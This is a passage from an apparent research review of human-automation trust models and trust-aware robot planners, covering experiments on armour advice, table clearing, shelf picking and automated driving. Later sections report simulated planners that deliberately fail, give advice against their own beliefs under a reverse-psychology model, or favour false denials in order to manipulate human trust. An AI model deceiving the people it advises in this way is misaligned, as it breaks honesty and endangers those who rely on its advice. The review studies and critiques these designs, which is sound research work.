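| 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

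The two-state model and the linear equation stay within about 0.02 of each other, although one treats trust as discrete and the other as continuous. The Beta model, which is also continuous, is 0.12 higher at 95 per cent. The learning rule therefore matters more here than whether trust is discrete. In the Beta model, only failures lower trust, so trust in a perfect aid eventually becomes complete. In the two-state model, 5 per cent of people with high trust lose it even after the aid succeeds. The expectation bias has a similar effect in the linear equation.

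Changing the two-state model's probabilities confirms this. Suppose a success never lowers trust and a failure never raises it. If a success changes low trust to high with probability 0.2 and a failure changes high trust to low with probability 0.3008, the long-run share in high trust equals the Beta model's prediction at every level of reliability.

Yang and colleagues' picture-memory experiment gives some evidence about which rule is better. Average final trust was 25 points higher for the 90 per cent reliable aid than for the 70 per cent one. The Beta model also predicts a difference of 25 points, while the other two models predict 16. The linear equation can't predict more than 20 with any coefficients, because its long-run trust can't rise faster than reliability does. The Beta model is less accurate at 80 per cent reliability, because it predicts a slightly larger rise from 80 to 90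 per cent than from 70 to 80, whereas most of the observed rise came between 70 and 80. This is only a rough test, since different people used each aid and their trust may not have settled after 40 trials.

### How quickly trust follows a change

An aid's reliability can also change while people are using it, for example after a software update or when the weather gets worse. Suppose the aid in the example is right 70 per cent of the time for 100 cases and 50 per cent of the time after that. In the two-state model, the share of people in the high-trust state falls from 0.61 to 0.48 within five cases of the change, which is nearly its new long-run level.

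The Beta model takes far longer to adjust. If α starts at 6 and β at 4, and each success adds 2 to α while each failure adds 3.008 to β, predicted trust is still 0.59 ten cases after the change. After 100 cases it is 0.50, about halfway to its new long-run level of 0.40. The model gives old and new cases equal weight, which makes sense only if the aid's ability is constant, as Guo and Yang assume.

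A modeller could make the Beta model give less weight to older cases by reducing α and β by 5 per cent before each update, so that trust mainly reflects the last 20 or so cases. But trust would then never become as steady as in the original model.

### Aids that improve or get worse

In *Trust with Increasing and Decreasing Reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) gave one group an aid that improved from 50 to 100 per cent reliability over 300 trials, and another group an aid that declined from 100 to 50. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports that trust fell in both groups. Trust therefore recovered poorly after low reliability, even when the aid became perfect. Participants' performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which suggests that they kept using its advice.

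The follow-up measured this use directly. Its 80 participants judged whether blue or orange squares were more common in images where the split was 51 to 49. They answered before and after seeing the aid's advice, and the aid's reliability changed by 10 percentage points after every block of 50 trials. When the aid disagreed with their first answer, people whose aid was improving switched to its answer more often, by about 2 percentage points per block. Switching fell by about 3 points per block among those whose aid was getting worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between the groups was. Average trust stayed about the same in both groups.

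Participants in these two experiments did not learn whether each answer was correct, so they couldn't see the successes and failures that most trust equations take as input. They could notice only whether the aid agreed with them. If a person is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated to the aid's, they will agree with a 50 per cent reliable aid half the time and with a perfect aid 70 per cent of the time. A 50-point increase in reliability then looks like a 20-point increase in agreement.

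Lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, though. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told another 80 people the right answer after every trial, and trust still did not follow reliability. The group that started with the perfect aid reported higher trust throughout. The test for this difference seems to treat repeated measurements from the same person as independent, so the difference is less certain than reported.

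None of the three example models reproduces this pattern. In the two-state model, the share in high trust would rise from about 0.47 to 0.86 in the improving group and fall by the same amount in the declining group. The Beta model, with the starting values above, gives these predictions:

| | After 50 trials | After 150 trials | After 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving aid | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
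| Declining aid | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The Beta model correctly predicts that people who started with the better aid would trust it more for nearly the whole session. But it also predicts that the groups would end with equal trust, because each would have seen 225 successes and 75 failures and the model does not account for their order. Holland and Neyedli found no sign that the groups converged.

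People may have formed an opinion in the first few trials and rarely revised it. A rule that gives first impressions a lot of weight and allows little later learning would fit these ratings better than any of the three models with new parameter values. It would not suit every task, since models with learning best described how most people judged the aid's reliability in Strickland and colleagues' experiments.

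### Different costs and types of error

A model that tracks only whether the aid's advice was right or wrong can fail in a new scenario, even if the aid's overall reliability stays the same. Hu and colleagues found that misses and false alarms affect trust differently, and people in the armour game responded differently to risky and safe recommendations.

Suppose a Beta model gives successes and false alarms a weight of 2 and misses a weight of 8. If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time and half its errors are misses, long-run trust is 0.62. A simpler model that gives every error a weight of 5 predicts the same value. If designers then adjust the aid so that 90 per cent of its errors are misses, with its accuracy unchanged, trust settles at 0.52. If 90 per cent are false alarms, it settles at 0.75. The simpler model still predicts 0.62 in both cases. Researchers could refit its single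 error weight for each new version of the aid, but they could not work out the next weight from the old one. A model with separate weights could be reused without refitting, provided that each kind of error still affected trust as much as before.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, applied the Beta model to a task with a trade-off between time and health. Participants searched 100 simulated houses for threats, and a drone advised them whether to send in an armoured robot vehicle first. Using the vehicle took about 10 seconds. Going in without it was faster, but a soldier lost 5 points of health if there was a threat. The researchers counted the drone's advice as a success if following it would have given a higher immediate reward, combining health and time, than doing the opposite.

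This definition lets the old equation run in the new task, but it ignores the size of the loss. As long as an injury is a greater loss than a 10-second delay, advice counts as a success exactly when the drone is right about the threat, so an injury and a short delay have the same effect on the model's trust estimate. The definition also depends on hindsight, so sensible advice to use the vehicle counts as a failure if a threat was likely but absent.

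Bhat and colleagues fitted the model's four parameters to each person and reported an RMSE of 0.127, compared with 0.072 in Guo and Yang's drone-surveillance task. The model received more ratings in the new test (each person's first 20 and then every fifth one), which should have made the test easier in that respect. The higher error can't be attributed to the costs alone, because the people and the drone's behaviour also differed. The drone chose its advice partly to gain trust, especially early in the mission, so its reliability may not have been constant. The equation was still usable after refitting, but its accuracy in the first task poorly predicted its accuracy in the second.

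### From armour advice to automated driving

The armour model represents people who receive advice and then act. Akash, Jain and Misu (2020), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, built a similar POMDP for a car that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches and can take over. They used a driving simulator with city intersections. Both models have high and low trust and high and low workload as hidden states, but most other parts differ:

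| | Armour advice | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The mission waits | The automation continues |
| Sign of trust | Agreeing with a recommendation | Leaving the automation on |
| Sign of workload | Response time | Where the driver looks |
| Information the system can add | Sensor bar, thermal images | Augmented-reality cues on the driver's view |
| Other inputs | Recommendation, last outcome | Reliability, traffic, pedestrians |
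| Input combinations | 12 | 24 |
| Does workload affect the next trust state? | No | Yes |

The probabilities in the two models can't be compared one by one because they describe different actions. The armour model's 98 per cent is the chance that someone with high trust accepts a recommendation. The corresponding number in the driving model is the chance that a driver with high trust leaves the automation on, which can happen because the driver does nothing. The models also represent the automation's performance differently. The armour model includes whether the last recommendation was right, while the driving model includes whether reliability is low, medium or high.

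Transition probabilities also depend on the length of a step. If high trust persists from one building to the next with probability 0.9, it lasts ten buildings on average. With the same probability per second of driving, it would last only ten seconds on average. A modeller who switches from separate decisions to continuous supervision must at least rescale these values, even if people's attitudes change equally fast in real time.

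The largest structural change is the link between trust and workload. Neither influences the other in the armour model, but in the driving model the next state of each depends on the present state of both. Akash and colleagues still assume that the next trust and workload states are independent of each other, given the present states and inputs.

The link between workload and trust matters when the scenario changes. Suppose, for example, that drivers with high trust keep it from one step to the next with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.7 under high workload, and that drivers with low trust move to high trust with probability 0.3 in either case. For simplicity, suppose also that workload doesn't depend on trust. On quiet roads, where workload is high 20 per cent of the time, drivers keep high trust with an average probability of 0.86 and spend 68 per cent of the time in high trust.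 On busy roads, where workload is high 60 per cent of the time, these figures fall to 0.78 and 58 per cent. A model without workload could fit either kind of road but would need new probabilities for the other, while a model with workload could use the same probabilities for both.

The price is a larger model. The armour model has 24 transition probabilities for trust and 24 for workload. If every combination of inputs in the driving model has its own probabilities, it has 192:

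4 combinations of trust and workload × 24 combinations of inputs × 2 next states = 192

The driving model also keeps the assumption that trust affects only reliance and workload affects only gaze. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with earlier research, which found that trust and reliance are less closely related when workload is high. They assume that the link between the trust and workload states captures such effects. If it doesn't, the model may overestimate the trust of a busy driver who leaves the automation on, and the size of the error will change with the traffic.

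The move to driving shows that researchers can use the same kind of model in two domains. But the driving model has new inputs, new signs of trust and probabilities fitted to new data, so it doesn't show that data from one domain help to predict behaviour in the other.

The two-state models of other tasks suggest that behaviour varies much more between tasks when trust is low than when it is high. In the armour, shelf and delivery tasks, people with high trust nearly always accepted the robot's advice or let it work. When trust was low, their behaviour ranged from almost never accepting armour advice to sending the delivery robot about half the time. A modeller could reasonably start with a value from an earlier task for high-trust behaviour, but would need new data on low-trust behaviour.

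Time away from a system is another change of scenario. *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, a master's thesis from Purdue University, studied people in a driving simulator in two sessions a week apart. It predicted trust with a nonlinear equation based on past values, behaviour, bodily signals and the driving environment. Trust changed differently in the two sessions, but the analysis suggested that a single model might capture both. Most of the other experiments lasted one session, so they don't show how a week without the aid affects trust.

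### Different people

Bhat and colleagues grouped their 45 participants in the house-search task in the same way as Guo and Yang, and found the same three types of user (Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers). McMahon, Akash and colleagues had earlier found distinct types of trust dynamics by clustering Markov models, so such types also appear with models other than the Beta model.

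When a model transfers poorly to a new task, the remedy depends on the type of person. The Beta model's equations work for both Bayesian decision makers and disbelievers, but with different parameter values for each group. For oscillators, whose ratings keep swinging, the equations themselves seem to fail. Bhat and colleagues suggest using different models for different types.

If a short questionnaire could identify a new user's type, a designer could choose the right model before the person used the aid. Bhat and colleagues compared the groups on eight traits. Disbelievers expected less from automation than either of the other groups did, and they were less extroverted than oscillators. The three groups also differed overall in agreeableness. However, testing eight traits makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. After a standard correction for this, only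 the difference in expectations would remain significant, and only barely.

Expectations are also the most plausible predictor, because they resemble the expectation bias in the three-state model. Oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers, but they reported this after the task, so frustration can't help classify new users in advance. The oscillators' frustration may also have resulted from their experience with the drone rather than caused their trust to change.

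Researchers have since built a decision tree, which uses a series of simple questions about personal characteristics to identify a person's type with 70 per cent accuracy. If, say, 65 per cent of people were Bayesian decision makers, this would be only slightly more accurate than assigning everyone to that type.

The surveillance and house-search experiments found the same types but involved different people, so they don't show whether individuals keep their type from one task to another. Someone whose trust oscillates with one drone might have steady trust in another. If type depends on the task as much as on the person, a questionnaire that predicts type in one task may not predict it in another.

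A change in the mix of people can also look like a change in how trust works. Suppose trust in an aid settles at 0.05 for disbelievers and 0.75 for everyone else. Average trust is 0.68 with 10 per cent disbelievers and 0.54 with 30 per cent. A model with one set of parameters for everyone would need refitting for the second population, even though both types respond as before, while a model with separate groups would only need its proportions updated.

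### What reviewers say about generalizability

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues judged how far many trust models could generalize, although they did not include the trust POMDPs. They were most favourable to these three:

- *Gao and Lee's model* could apply to other tasks because it uses the operator's beliefs about automatic and manual capability, and can update them as new information arrives.
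- *OPTIMo* could apply wherever an operator's reliance is visible throughout the task. Modellers could add risk, task difficulty and self-confidence.
- *The Beta model* could apply wherever researchers record the automation's performance and people's trust ratings.

They were more doubtful about Lee and Moray's equation and the three-state model because of the data these require. But the same objections apply to the Beta model, because it needs both a performance record and a history of trust ratings.

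In a step-function model by Monir Rabby and colleagues, trust depends on whether the robot's performance passes certain thresholds relative to the person's. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, who review the model, think that researchers could use it elsewhere by redefining performance, but that it may fail when something unusual disrupts the task and trust needs repair. They also note that the model includes prior beliefs, which form over hours or years, while its data come from trials only seconds or minutes apart.

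All these judgements are about whether someone could supply a model's inputs in another task. The model needs those inputs, but having them is little evidence that it will be accurate. Bhat and colleagues could supply the Beta model's inputs in another task by redefining success, but its error was still about 75 per cent higher than in the original task. None of the judgements is based on fitting a model in one scenario and using the same parameters to predict trust in another.

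### Designing a fair test of transfer

A test of transfer should score each model three times on the same unseen data from the new scenario: with all its old parameters, with new starting values only, and with every parameter refitted. It should also score a simple baseline, such as always predicting a person's first rating. Suppose this baseline has an RMSE of 0.12. If a model's RMSE is 0.15 with its old parameters and 0.07 after refitting, its equations work in the new scenario but its old parameters don't. If refitting only lowers the RMSE to 0.12, the equations probably don't suit the new scenario, or there are too few data to fit them.

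Experiments should change one aspect of the aid's behaviour at a time. To test the effect of reliability, researchers would keep the stakes and the mix of errors the same, and randomly assign some people to an improving aid and others to a declining one. They would also need to record what people could see. In the colour task without feedback, participants could not see the aid's true accuracy, so the suitable input to a model is agreement between the person and the aid.

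The experiment must also separate experience with the aid from time spent on the task. If everyone starts using the aid at once, a change after 100 cases could come from trust, practice or fatigue. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with the way behaviour changes over repeated use. They recommend estimating four effects at any given point in a trial:

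- The *global effect* compares people who have had the aid for every case with people who have never had it.
- The *immediate effect* compares people who are using the aid for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The *habituation effect* compares people who have always had the aid with people who are using it for the first time.
- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the aid with people who have never had it.

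Suppose that, at the hundredth case, doctors are right 70 per cent of the time if they have never had the aid, 80 per cent if they are using it for the first time, 76 per cent if they have always had it and 67 per cent if they have just lost it. The immediate effect is +10 points, the habituation effect is −4 and the global effect is their sum, +6. The skilling effect is −3. A trial that measured only the global effect would show that the aid helps, but not that it helps less as doctors get used to it.

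Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four. It randomly assigns some people to have the aid throughout and others never to have it, while the rest start or stop using it at different times. Many trials instead randomize whether to show the aid's advice on each case. This can bias the results, because using the aid on earlier cases may change how people make later unaided decisions. Their design avoids this bias, but its estimates vary more, so it may need more people.

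Wang and Baiocchi's staggered design is meant to measure how assistance affects decisions, but it could also help compare trust models. In the Beta model, a failure should affect an experienced user less than a newcomer with the same trust rating, whereas a linear equation with fixed coefficients predicts the same change for both. Researchers could test this by showing both groups the same error on the hundredth case, when everyone has spent equally long on the task. People who stop using the aid and later resume would also show whether trust changes without new experience.

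Researchers would need to add to this design to test transfer. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial, so a study of changing reliability would have to randomize the changes as well. To find out whether individuals keep their parameters, researchers would need the same people to work in both scenarios, with half starting in each. They would also need to collect both trust ratings and choices, since the two can differ.

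Very reliable aids require especially long tests. An aid that is 70 per cent reliable makes about 30 errors in 100 cases, while one that is 95 per cent reliable makes that many in about 600. A short test could show whether people trust the better aid more, but not whether each person still reacts to an error as the old parameters predict.

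## Using trust models to decide what an aid should show or do

Akash and colleagues chose a POMDP for their armour-advice robot because it can estimate a person's trust and calculate which action will give the best result. A two-state model needs data to estimate its many transition probabilities, but that data may be worth collecting if planning with the model leads to better actions.

That argument is good against a plain hidden Markov model, which has no actions, but weaker against difference equations, because continuous models also support planning. In their own comparison of the two kinds of model, Akash and colleagues list a rule for choosing the best actions under both.

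### How much the armour robot should show

The armour planner controls only transparency, the amount of information on the screen. It measures results in seconds lost. The first loss is the search time in the game: 7 seconds in heavy armour, 3 in light armour, or 23 in light armour if there are gunmen. The second loss is the person's response time. A weight, ζ, combines the two:

total loss = ζ × search time + (1 − ζ) × response time

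With ζ = 0.50, a second of search time counts as much as a second of response time, which suits the players' instruction to finish as fast as possible. With ζ = 0.91, it counts about ten times as much, and with ζ = 0.95, 19 times as much. Suppose extra information would move someone from low to high workload, adding about 2.3 seconds to their response. At ζ = 0.50, the information is worth showing only if it saves more than 2.3 seconds of search time, but at ζ = 0.91 it has to save only 0.22 seconds.

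Finding the exact best policy for a POMDP can take too long, because the computing time grows very quickly with the number of actions and observations. Akash and colleagues used an approximation called Q-MDP:

1. Assume that trust and workload are visible, and calculate the expected total loss for each action in each state.
2. Average these losses using the current belief about the person's state.
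3. Choose the transparency level with the lowest average.

For example, suppose the first step gives these losses, ignoring workload:

low transparency: 60 seconds if trust is high, 80 if it is low
high transparency: 66 seconds if trust is high, 68 if it is low

If the belief in high trust is 0.8, low transparency is better, with an average loss of 64 seconds against 66.4 for high transparency. If the belief is 0.6, high transparency is better, with an average loss of 66.8 seconds against 68 for low transparency.

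Q-MDP plans as if the person's state will become known after the next action, so it doesn't account for the value of an action that reveals that state. This probably matters little for trust in the armour game, where each answer almost reveals the trust state anyway, but response times are a less certain sign of workload.

With ζ = 0.50, the resulting policy mostly chose medium transparency and never high. With the two larger weights, it chose high transparency when the person's trust was very likely high, to discourage them from accepting wrong advice.

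In the model, the thermal images can help only by changing trust, but a real person can use them to reject wrong advice and accept right advice.

### Testing the transparency policies

Akash and colleagues tested the policies in two online studies. After removing people with very slow responses, as before, they kept 100 of 120 participants in the first study and 97 of 104 in the second. Everyone completed three missions in random order. The first study compared fixed high transparency with the policies for ζ = 0.50 and ζ = 0.95. The second compared fixed medium and fixed high transparency with the policy for ζ = 0.91. Neither study included fixed low transparency, so the data for that setting came from the original 196 participants.

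Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions but slower responses than fixed low transparency. All three adaptive policies fell between these two on both measures, so none beat the best fixed setting on either. They offered a choice of trade-offs between decision quality and speed, and larger weights gave results closer to fixed high transparency. The policy for ζ = 0.91 led to better decisions than fixed medium transparency, but slower responses.

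A policy can still be useful if it falls between two fixed settings, as these invented results for one mission show:

| Policy | Search time | Response time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low transparency | 130 | 15 | 145 |
| Fixed high transparency | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| Random switching between them | 115 | 30 | 145 |
| Switching based on trust | 110 | 30 | 140 |

Random switching and switching based on trust both give intermediate results, but only switching based on trust saves time overall. Akash and colleagues didn't test random switching, and they reported the two measures separately instead of the weighted total that each policy was meant to improve. Their results show that the weight controls the trade-off, but they don't show that estimating trust improved it.

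They also fitted the model to missions in which transparency stayed constant, but the adaptive policies sometimes changed it rapidly. The model cannot represent how such changes affect trust or workload.

### Clearing a table in the right order

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a POMDP to choose the order in which a robot arm clears a table. The table holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the arm moves towards an object, the person can leave it alone or step in and move the object themselves. The team scores these points:

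| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers fitted their model, which they call a trust-POMDP, to data from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot and answered four questions about their trust after each object. As in Sheng and colleagues' later route planner, the fitted model uses a linear equation to describe how trust changes on a continuous scale, but the robot plans with seven discrete trust levels.

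The rule for choices is of the same kind, so the chance of leaving the robot alone depends on the points at stake and the person's confidence that it will succeed. For the glass, a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces that chance from 86 to 35 per cent. For a bottle, the same fall reduces it only from 71 to 67 per cent, because dropping a bottle loses no points.

Including trust improved the prediction of people's choices only slightly, raising the log-likelihood from −156.40 to −153.37. The version with trust needs two coefficients per type of object to set the person's confidence, instead of one. By a common rule of thumb, three extra parameters are worthwhile if they raise the log-likelihood by more than 3, so the improvement of 3.03 is borderline.

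The planner that used trust moved the bottles first and the glass last, so that people would see several successes before the riskiest attempt. The comparison planner treated people's trust as fixed and moved the most valuable object first. In both experiments the robot always succeeded, so people could only lose points by stepping in.

In the online experiment, 101 people worked with the trust-based planner and 100 with the other planner. The trust-based planner earned significantly more points, and people working with it stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. In the laboratory, with a real robot and ten people per group, the trust-based planner again earned significantly more points. Nobody in the trust-based group stepped in for the can, and people in that group stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass.

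These experiments show that the order of the objects matters, as the trust model predicted. But the robot may not have needed to estimate trust while it worked, because a designer could have given it a fixed rule to start with the safest objects.

### Failing on purpose

High trust is harmful if the robot is likely to break the glass. Chen and colleagues examined this case by assuming the robot fails with the glass 90 per cent of the time. Leaving the robot alone then gives an average score of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should step in. The robot's best plan was to take the glass first, while trust was still low.

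The researchers then let the robot fail deliberately and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points. The new plan starts with the can, partly to find out how much the person trusts the robot. If the person steps in, the robot doesn't need to reduce trust further. If the person leaves it alone, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower trust, so the person is more likely to stop it when it reaches for the glass.

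Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points. This is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass, since 0.9 / 7.8 is about 0.12. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be at least 38 percentage points.

Starting with the can helps partly because it provides information about trust. Q-MDP does not account for this benefit. Chen and colleagues instead used SARSOP, an algorithm that does.

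The researchers tested deliberate failure only in simulation. Over 10,000 runs, the plan that included deliberate failures scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that tried to maximize trust. Maximizing trust can therefore reduce performance in the model, but real people might not respond to deliberate failures as the model predicts. The model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, which might stop being true if they noticed that it was failing on purpose. A robot that could talk, unlike this arm, might simply warn the person about the glass.

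### Deciding when to ask for help

In the shelf experiment, Mangalindan and colleagues gave the team 3 points if the robot succeeded, −4 if it failed, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the supervisor interrupted it. They then used their fitted two-state model to find the best policy. Under this policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and asks for help with difficult ones unless the estimated probability that the supervisor's trust is high exceeds about 0.73.

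The fitted probabilities explain this threshold. If nobody interrupts, an attempt at a difficult object earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Including the chance of an interruption, the expected scores are:

attempt when trust is high: 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.18
attempt when trust is low: 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.54
ask for help: 1

An attempt and a request have equal expected scores when the belief is about 0.725. Planning ahead gave almost exactly the same threshold, so the effect of each action on future trust made little difference to the policy. The trust model mainly helped by indicating when the supervisor was likely to interrupt.

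The comparison policy ignored trust and used the overall interruption rate, which was 18.5 per cent for difficult objects. At that rate, an attempt was worth an expected 1.02 points, slightly more than the 1 point for asking for help, so the robot never asked. If the rate had been above 20 per cent, it would have asked every time.

The researchers tested both policies with 20 new participants and kept data from 18. Each person completed 40 trials with each policy. The median score was 84 with the trust-based policy and 69 with the other, a significant difference. Participants also reported more trust in the robot after using the trust-based policy, with an average questionnaire score of 50.7 compared with 44.9.

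The experiment didn't include a robot that always asks for help with difficult objects. At the robot's original success rates, that policy would be expected to score about 76. Including it would have helped test whether the robot needed to estimate trust at all.

### Planning with a continuous trust level

Mangalindan and Srivastava used a difference equation to plan requests for help in a similar task. Their supervisors also had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball, so the model tracked engagement with this second task as well as trust. They fitted it to data from 11 people, who rated their trust from 0 to 10. Leaving out random variation, the trust equation is:

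next T = 0.92 × T + effect of the latest event

On difficult objects, the effect is 0.78 for a success, −0.43 for a failure and 0.52 for a request for help. An interruption has an effect of −0.12. Trust of 7 becomes 7.22 after a success, 6.01 after a failure, 6.96 after a request for help and 6.32 after an interruption. The researchers conclude that asking for help can increase trust, but in their equation it does so only if trust is below 6.5.

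During the test, the robot estimated trust from supervisors' behaviour instead of asking for ratings. It used a particle filter, which can handle yes-or-no observations such as whether the supervisor interrupted. It chose its actions by model predictive control, which meant that at each step it planned five trials ahead, carried out the first action and then planned again.

The result was again a threshold policy. The robot asked for help with a difficult object if engagement was low or if trust was below a level that depended on engagement. Five people tried both this policy and a policy that never asked for help. The median score was 65.75 with the threshold policy and 57 with the other, and there were 16 interruptions in total with the threshold policy and 23 with the other. Five people are too few to establish the size of the benefit, but the experiment shows that planning is possible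 without dividing trust into high and low states.

Some uses of trust estimates need even less planning. Azevedo-Sa et al. (2020) designed a system for automated cars that encourages drivers who trust the car too little and warns those who trust it too much. It reduced the average time drivers spent trusting the car too little or too much by about 40 per cent.

In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) used continuous hidden states to plan how an automated car should merge when it repeatedly meets the same driver. One hidden state is the driver's belief, from 0 to 1, about whether the car will give way. A particle filter tracks this belief, and the planner compares many possible sequences of actions, balancing the car's influence over the driver against its predictability. In a user study, people trusted this car significantly more than one that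 used unpredictability to maintain its influence, and the two cars performed similarly.

Discrete states still have an advantage when an action is useful mainly because it reveals how much the person trusts the aid, since algorithms such as SARSOP can calculate the value of that information. Mangalindan and Srivastava's planner treats its estimates of trust and engagement as exact, so, like Q-MDP, it assigns no value to reducing uncertainty. But designers can get this advantage without fitting a two-state model, since Chen and colleagues obtained their discrete levels from a continuous equation. Jeevanandam and Jain's 2026 driving model can also take transparency as an input, though they have used the model only to estimate drivers' states and predict reliance, not to choose what the car should show.

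### What people do when they distrust an aid

A planner also needs to know what people do when they don't follow advice. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated two possibilities in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*. In the *disuse model*, a person who doesn't follow the robot's recommendation uses their own judgement, while in the *reverse-psychology model* they do the opposite of what it recommends.

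In the simulation, a robot scans 15 sites and advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each one. A Beta model tracks trust, and the chance that the person follows the advice equals their expected trust. Injury and lost time combine into these costs:

| | Wears gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Suppose that trust is only 0.2 and the robot puts the chance of a threat at 80 per cent. Wearing gear has an expected cost of 58.8, and going without it costs 89.2. Suppose also that a person using their own judgement would wear gear with probability 0.6. The expected cost of each recommendation is then:

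| Robot's advice | Disuse model | Reverse-psychology model |
|---|---|---|
| Wear gear | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| No gear | 74.6 | 64.9 |

Under the disuse model, the robot should give honest advice. Under the reverse-psychology model, it should advise against gear even when it believes there is probably a threat. The bad advice reduces trust, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite of what the robot advises next time. The planner can therefore benefit from keeping trust low.

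Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated missions for each combination of the robot's assumption and the person's actual behaviour. With an accurate robot, the average scores were as follows, where scores closer to zero are better:

| Robot assumes | Person's behaviour | Initial trust 0.33 | Initial trust 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | −700 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | −716 |
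| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | −798 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 | −801 |

When initial trust was low, the wrong assumption led to a loss of 98 points if the person used their own judgement and 110 if they did the opposite. When initial trust was high, the losses were only 16 and 3 points.

To discourage manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a reward for correct recommendations that was largest at the first sites. With low initial trust, this improved the score from −809 to −763 when the robot wrongly assumed reverse psychology. When that assumption was right, the score fell from −768 to −833. The robot could still give misleading advice at the last site, where there was no future trust to gain.

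A planner rewarded only for trust might also deceive people by issuing false denials. Mangalindan and colleagues plan to use their delivery-robot model to manage trust, and in that model denials are the best way to preserve high trust after a failure.

The armour model is in effect a reverse-psychology model, because people with low trust almost always refuse the robot's choice, and with only two kinds of armour, refusing one means taking the other. If they used their own judgement, they would often agree with the robot by coincidence. The armour planner couldn't exploit these refusals by giving false advice, since it controlled only transparency.

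The shelf robot's policy also depends on how supervisors with low trust behave. The chance that such a supervisor lets the robot attempt a difficult object is estimated at 0.43, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.15. The simple calculation above would give a threshold of 0.79 if the true chance were 0.28, and 0.61 if it were 0.58.

### Why a successful policy can have a wrong trust model

A policy only needs to choose good actions, and models that estimate trust differently can lead to the same choices. Suppose the shelf robot assigns a probability of 1 to high trust and then fails with a difficult object. Its planning model lowers that probability to 0.67. Asking for help with a difficult object raises it to 0.71, and asking a second time raises it to 0.75. The robot therefore asks for help with the next two difficult objects and then tries one itself. A robot with no trust model could do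 the same by counting its requests after each failure.

A policy can also succeed for reasons that its model leaves out. Assuming the robot's success rates were unchanged, the fitted shelf model would predict an average score of about 79 in the second experiment, even if trust stayed high throughout. The median score was 84. Luck may explain the difference, or supervisors may have been good at interrupting only the attempts that were about to fail.

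In Chen and colleagues' experiments, average trust did not differ significantly between the two planners, but people intervened less with the trust-based one. The researchers suggest that early successes raised trust more than later ones. The trust-based planner still worked, although their equation does not include a separate effect of timing.

A stronger test would run the same planner with different models of the person, including one that tracks only recent failures and answers, and check how well each model predicts trust ratings and interruptions under the new policy. If only the model with a trust state predicted both well, that would be evidence that it describes trust correctly, as well as that it is useful.
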